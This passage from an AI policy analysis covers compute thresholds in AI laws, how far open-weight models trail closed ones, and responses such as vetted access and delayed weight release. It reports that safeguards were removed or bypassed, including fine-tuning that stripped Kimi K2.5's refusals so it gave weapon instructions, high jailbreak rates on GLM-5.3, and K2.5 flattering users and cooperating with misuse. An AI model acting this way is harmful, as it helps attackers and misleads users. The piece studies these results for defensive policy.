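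The reply also depends on the base model being above the threshold, which is often doubtful for open-weight models. V3's training compute was only about a third of the EU's threshold by the rule of thumb. Lambert estimates that post-training added little to that for R1, so R1 was probably also below every threshold now in law.

The same rule gives the amount of training data that would take the largest recent open-weight models over each line.

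| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Ergo | 55 billion | 30 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |

Kimi K3 probably reached the EU's threshold, since it needed only slightly more training data than V3 to do so. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it would have needed about 11 times as much data as V3. Very long reinforcement learning could make up some of the difference, but all three models may well fall outside the state laws. If Kimi K3 is below the American threshold, developers can release a model close to the frontier on the Epoch index, and any model made from it, without having any duties under state law.

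California's legislature left this gap on purpose, so "loophole" is a slightly misleading word for it, though lawmakers probably had smaller base models in mind more than cheap improvements to large ones. The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, at which point the state may need another law. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but do not require it.

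The EU is under pressure to change its threshold for a different reason. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the 10^25 threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Raising the threshold would spare the Commission from supervising many ordinary models, but it would also exclude more of the base models that followers can improve.

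### Other triggers

Lawmakers could regulate developers by their size instead of by the compute used to train each model. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a rule would apply to a high-revenue company however little it spent on training its models. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal bills, points out that it would miss a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell.

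A later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is meant to fix this with several tiers. According to the same commentary, any developer that trains a model above a compute threshold would have to publish information and report incidents, whatever its revenue. Stricter duties would depend on both revenue and AI spending, and the top tier would include about five companies. None of these tiers would cover a start-up that spends $25,000 post-training someone else's model. That may be acceptable if Tse and colleagues are right that well-resourced actors pose most of the risk, but the stricter tiers could also miss criminal groups and foreign governments, which don't have to report revenue.

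A trigger based on measured capability would address the danger directly. The Commission can already designate models below its compute threshold and says it may take benchmarks into account when deciding which models are general-purpose. But a score describes a model only as it was when it was tested. Suppose a law applied to models that scored at least 50 percent on a dangerous task. It would exempt a model that scored 48 percent, even though cheap post-training might soon add ten points, as Feng and colleagues' method did for one student model in mathematics.

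Testers could allow for this by applying the best available post-training before they measure the model, or by setting a lower threshold. They would then have to repeat the work as methods improved. Somebody would also have to decide which of the thousands of modified models to test, and a developer that hopes to avoid regulation has a reason not to test thoroughly. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal executive order on voluntary oversight of frontier models leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to choose a compute threshold. An official with that discretion can respond to new methods faster than a legislature can, but developers cannot tell in advance what the official will decide.

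The remaining option is to keep counting operations but add the teacher's training to the student's total. Suppose a follower uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that learns from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26. The student's total would be 2.01 × 10^26, and all three states would treat it as a frontier model. If the law also attributed that total to the student's developer, a follower could no longer avoid the law's duties by copying a model that another developer trained with far more compute.

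Without a minimum, this rule would cover far too much, because someone who fine-tuned a tiny model on a hundred of Claude's answers would inherit Claude's compute total. New York's $5 million minimum would have solved that problem, but it would also have exempted the estimated run on Kimi K3, even at $1.25 million. The follower may also not know how much compute was used to train the teacher, since leading companies rarely publish the figure. Regulators could presume a value, as the EU already does for developers who modify existing models. It would be harder to decide what counts as a teacher when, as in DeepSeek's case, a base model has learned from web pages that happen to contain answers from another company's model.

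Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would do almost nothing to catch models trained with weak supervisors. Training a supervisor with 1.5 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2 percent of the EU's threshold. Regulators would have to include the compute used to train the supervisor's own teachers to reach a large total, and some supervisors would have no teachers.

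In principle, only a rule triggered by a model's capabilities could cover all these methods, but that kind of rule is the hardest to administer. A more practical rule would use compute or spending to decide which developers it covers, and require them to test what cheap post-training can do to a model before they publish its weights, because no one can keep the model from spreading after that. New York's abandoned testing requirement came close to this, although its $100 million threshold would have left out many developers of open-weight models.

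California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can know before training that a rule will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Revenue meets both criteria better than capability tests do, and outsiders can rarely verify a compute total. The department can only make recommendations. Late amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, so any change will need another vote of the legislature.

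## How large the lead is and what it buys

Testing a model before publishing its weights matters most if open-weight models are close to the best ones. In late 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by two to seven months in capability, depending on who measured and how, and by much more in safeguards. Whether the capability lead makes anyone safer depends on how developers and defenders use the time.

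### Kimi K3 against the best closed models

In July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well the model could break into computer systems. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), compares Kimi K3 with the strongest American models on two tests.

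"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. ExploitBench has 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Models get partial credit for results such as crashing the program. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American models' overall ExploitBench score.

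| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the network attack | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to the highest level | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and scored 24 percent on ExploitBench.

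The two tests show different weaknesses. Kimi K3 could not turn any of the browser flaws into a full exploit, but it could complete the network attack, only not reliably. An attacker who can try again can partly make up for that. If its chance of success is really one in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

which is about the same as for a single attempt by one of the best American models. Extra attempts are cheap, too. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a real network, however, failed attempts may alert the defenders. The simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

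### The lag in months

Researchers often measure the capability lead as the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

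Estimates of the lead tend to be longer for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a hacking-only version of the same index and tests GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. But CAISI (2026) found that the older GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier at hacking than in general. The most recent figures come from Raschka (2026), whose *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

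| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | General | about 6 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry on GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
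| Raschka on Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | about 3 months |
| Raschka on Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | General | about 6 months |

A difference of two or three months between these estimates may come from the choice of tests or the date of the estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

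There is little sign that the general lag has been shrinking steadily. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The larger change came earlier. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, gives Llama 2 a composite score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5, although GPT-4o was then seven months old.

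If cheap methods were quickly eroding the general lead, these figures should be falling, though they could stay flat if the leaders are speeding up too. A four-month lag can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. GLM-5.2 matched the narrow hacking skills of models from February 2026, but in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

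GLM-5.3 soon closed part of that gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, reports that the model can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model. Kimi K3's July results are therefore already out of date as a measure of what downloadable models can do.

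### The lead in safeguards

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. UK AISI and CAISI had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test does not show how often those safeguards would have blocked the same work. SaferAI compared refusals more directly and found that GLM-5.2 refused nothing, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused consistently.

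CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model helped develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. But it seemed better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated at resisting jailbreaks and hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. SaferAI's finding therefore describes how GLM-5.2 handled one set of tasks, and does not mean that Z.ai had done no safety training.

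The older Kimi K2.5 is another mixed case. In *Import AI 454*, Clark summarizes an evaluation by researchers from several universities and AI safety programs. The researchers found that K2.5 was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas with both civilian and military uses, but refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also flattered users more and cooperated more readily with misuse. At hacking, it was behind the Western models but well ahead of DeepSeek V3.2. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and some of the researchers belonged to its fellows program.

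K2.5 had some safety training, and at first it refused every request on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. An expert then fine-tuned it for about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing, and cut its refusals to 5 percent. The fine-tuned model gave detailed instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons, and kept nearly all its other abilities.

Z.ai made more effort with GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company trained it to reject malicious tasks, screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. Fasano and colleagues still bypassed its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that did not work on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed these tests, but CAISI and SaferAI also found weak safeguards in the previous version.

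Closed models vary as well. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix the model that everyone uses, while Z.ai and Moonshot can fix only the copies they host themselves.

Cheap post-training has little to do with this gap. Removing K2.5's refusals already cost less than $500 without a weak supervisor. A better training method would matter more if it made the same model better at hacking.

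### What helped followers catch up

GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that post-training alone can greatly improve a dangerous skill. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the new version was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

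But Z.ai's post-training was not cheap, because it used more training environments, more varied tasks and more computing power, and had the model practice hacking in controlled settings. GLM-5.3 shows how much conventional post-training can add, and so how much a weak supervisor would have to recover. Nobody has published an attempt to get the same improvement with a small model as the supervisor.

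The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was good at general tasks but poor at hacking because it had learned from Claude's answers through distillation, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. Moonshot could also have chosen to do less hacking training of its own. Z.ai's results with GLM-5.3 a month later show how much difference such training can make.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how followers can compete with much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. A follower can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs, but each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1. A new algorithm that triples the productivity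 of everyone's compute leaves the ratio at 10 to 1, but if training on the leader's outputs triples only the follower's productivity, the ratio falls to about 3.3 to 1.

Epoch AI doubts that followers invent methods faster, because most of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments and the leaders can run more of them. Copying ideas helps followers, but leaders can copy too, especially when followers publish their models. Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing of the three explanations and guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap by several times without closing it. Interconnects argues that distillation matters less, because a company cannot simply distill reinforcement learning environments or the systems needed to run them. But followers can increasingly buy the environments, since American data companies also sell to Chinese laboratories.

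Interconnects suggests that the time between training a model and releasing it is probably the most important factor. OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months, and Z.ai probably takes days. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower finishes an equally good one in July and releases it immediately. The releases are three months apart, but the follower reached that ability six months after the leader. Estimates based on release dates can therefore make followers look closer than they are, and they provide little information about models that companies use only internally.

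Neither Epoch AI nor Interconnects mentions weak supervision as an explanation for the followers' progress. A developer could be using it without saying so, but it has probably contributed little so far. The student models in published work were all much smaller than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, and much of the catching up happened before most of the methods appeared. Large-scale reinforcement learning, strong base models, engineering skill and distillation can explain the progress without it.

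The gap may also stop narrowing for unrelated reasons. In April, Epoch AI thought it was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls keep advanced chips from Chinese companies while American companies build enormous data centers. Frontier laboratories can also use more of the best AI to speed up their research.

### Whether developers use a lead for safety

If the months that OpenAI and Anthropic take before a release go partly to safety testing, they are already using some of their lead for safety. The delay gives Chinese developers time to keep improving their own models. Interconnects argues that the American companies have been able to accept this because demand for their models remained very high.

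A shorter lead could increase the pressure to cut testing. Suppose a company finishes a model five months before a follower can match it, and spends three of those months on testing. It then has two months with a clearly better product. If a cheap training method lets the follower catch up two months sooner, the same tests take up the whole lead. The company can still run them, but its sales staff and investors now have a reason to want them shorter.

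It is unclear whether a longer lead would produce more safety work or only more capable models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which is some reason to doubt that a lead would go toward safety. Its current policy still provides for delay when no competitor is close, which suggests that a lead could matter. But Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant, and with OpenAI and Google close behind, a few extra months over Moonshot or Z.ai would rarely be enough to trigger a delay.

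A lead gives a developer an opportunity to do safety work, but it isn't evidence that anyone is doing that work. Protecting the lead without a commitment about how to use it could benefit only the leading company.

### Time for everyone else

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a different case for delay in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The cost of reaching any given level of AI ability keeps falling, so an ability that only a few companies can build at first will eventually be available to many people. Preventing this permanently would require increasingly intrusive control over chips and software. Toner argues that governments should instead build defenses during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available.

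Under this view, somebody has to notice the new ability early, warn the people it threatens and help them prepare. The leader does not have to be especially virtuous or even stay ahead. Preparing for hacking means finding and repairing flaws, while preparing for biological threats could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling treatments, which may take years.

Mythos Preview was a test of the idea. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3's weights became public in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the defenders had a real but short head start.

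Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, show how attackers can exploit the delay. Mozilla publishes the code for some security fixes before it sends the finished update to Firefox users. GLM-5.3 used that code to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could read a victim's files and steal passwords. Defenders who repair thousands of flaws in public may also be helping attackers find them.

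Small changes in the lead matter most when defenders need about as much time as they have. If repairs take six months and the lead is four, attackers have the tool for two months before the defenses are ready. If cheap post-training shortens the lead to three months, that dangerous period grows by half, to three months. If repairs take three years, losing one month makes little difference. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI doubts that defenders can keep up. He told TechCrunch that ransomware crews can change tactics in a week but hospitals cannot.

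### Access and performance

Cheaper methods affect both followers and leaders. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of getting more out of the same compute. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, can reach a higher level than before.

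Suppose a model's score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the model becomes dangerous at a score of 60. Suppose also that a new method makes all compute ten times as productive.

| Developer | Units of compute | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10,000 | 80 | 100 |
| Follower | 1,000 | 60 | 80 |
| Small laboratory | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The small laboratory can now build a dangerous model, but the leader is still 20 points ahead and can build one more capable than any before it. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expect companies that invest heavily in compute to keep discovering new abilities first, even while older ones spread. They want those companies to test for dangers and share what they find, so that governments can prepare. Their view fits well with Toner's argument.

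Cheap post-training may favor followers more than the general case does, because it makes only part of the work cheaper. Suppose post-training takes 5 percent of the leader's compute, which is Lambert's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and becomes free. The leader can raise its pre-training compute from 95 to 100 percent of the budget, which in this example adds

20 × log10(100 / 95) ≈ 0.4 points

A follower that downloads a base model and can't afford conventional post-training might gain 10 points. The leader would gain more if post-training took a larger share of its budget. At a 50 percent share, moving the savings to pre-training would add 6 points. Leaders might also gain from trying many recipes on small models before choosing one for a large model, or from drawing out skills that conventional post-training has not.

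The follower's gain is uncertain too, because developers have already post-trained models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 heavily. Cheap post-training narrows the capability lead most when a strong base model is public and its developer has left much of its ability unused.

### What cheap post-training gives back

The same methods could make safety research cheaper. A university group that can afford to post-train a large model can study how refusals form, what training removes them and whether a weak supervisor can teach them. Outsiders need a model's weights to do this. AISI notes that some of its safety research requires open weights, and the discovery that anyone could remove K2.5's refusals for under $500 also depended on open weights.

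Developers who would otherwise skip safety training because of its cost could also start using it, since 100 prompts were enough to make some small models refuse harmful requests more often. This won't stop criminals, who will leave the safety training out.

More capable open-weight models also help defenders. When an incident involving OpenAI's models led to a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, safeguards prevented American models from helping with the investigation. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and it offers free scans to maintainers of open-source software.

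These benefits depend on the subject. In software, a tool that finds flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, because defenders can repair the flaws they find. In biology, a model that helps someone make a pathogen does not help others make a vaccine as quickly. The case for cheap post-training is therefore stronger for programming and security research than for laboratory protocols.

### Responses and the lead they protect

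| Response | What it protects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | The capability lead | Cheap post-training needs few chips |
| Vetted access to the strongest models | Defenders' time | Excludes many small security teams |
| Delayed release of weights | Defenders' time | Other developers may not wait |
| Safety training and filters on open-weight models | The lead in safeguards | Users can remove them |
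| Joint limits on the pace of development | Developers' time for safety work | Rivals have to join and comply |
| Faster security updates | Nothing by itself, but makes any lead more useful | Takes money and skilled staff |

Export controls mainly affect pre-training, which needs thousands of advanced chips. They can keep a rival from building the next strong base model, but not from improving one it has already downloaded. Feng and colleagues' transfer took 32 GPU-hours, and no export rule is likely to block access to that little compute.

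Vetted access can give defenders a head start of months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Hugging Face's trouble during the breach shows the drawback: a defender needs help immediately and may not have been approved. Z.ai objects that this system leaves advanced defenses in the hands of a few companies. Larger emergency access programs could answer much of that objection, but someone would still have to decide which unfamiliar applicants to trust.

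Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while selected partners tested the model. The delay was better than nothing and would be easy for other developers to copy, but it was short compared with the nearly five months that Project Glasswing had. Defenders had only four days at most to act on the first test results for Kimi K3, because AISI and CAISI published them on July 23 and Moonshot had promised the weights by July 27. A waiting period after an independent test would be more useful if its length depended on how long repairs would take.

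Safety training and filters work only when users choose to keep them, but they are still worth adding to open-weight models because most users are not trying to remove them. For example, Mistral has released a small filter called Shieldstral that a business can run alongside any model.

A joint limit on the pace of development would address the problem Anthropic cites as its reason for abandoning unilateral pauses, but only if it included the followers, or at least the developers closest to the frontier. Otherwise, a company that stops only gives its rivals time to catch up.

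Faster security updates are the least contentious of these responses because they help whether the lead is two months or seven, and however followers catch up. Mozilla could deliver fixes sooner after publishing them without waiting for an agreement with China or a decision about who deserves access to Mythos. Interconnects calls for governments or industry groups to organize such preparation across all software. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models does not cover open-weight ones, so it may miss the point at which attackers everywhere gain the ability that defenders are preparing for.
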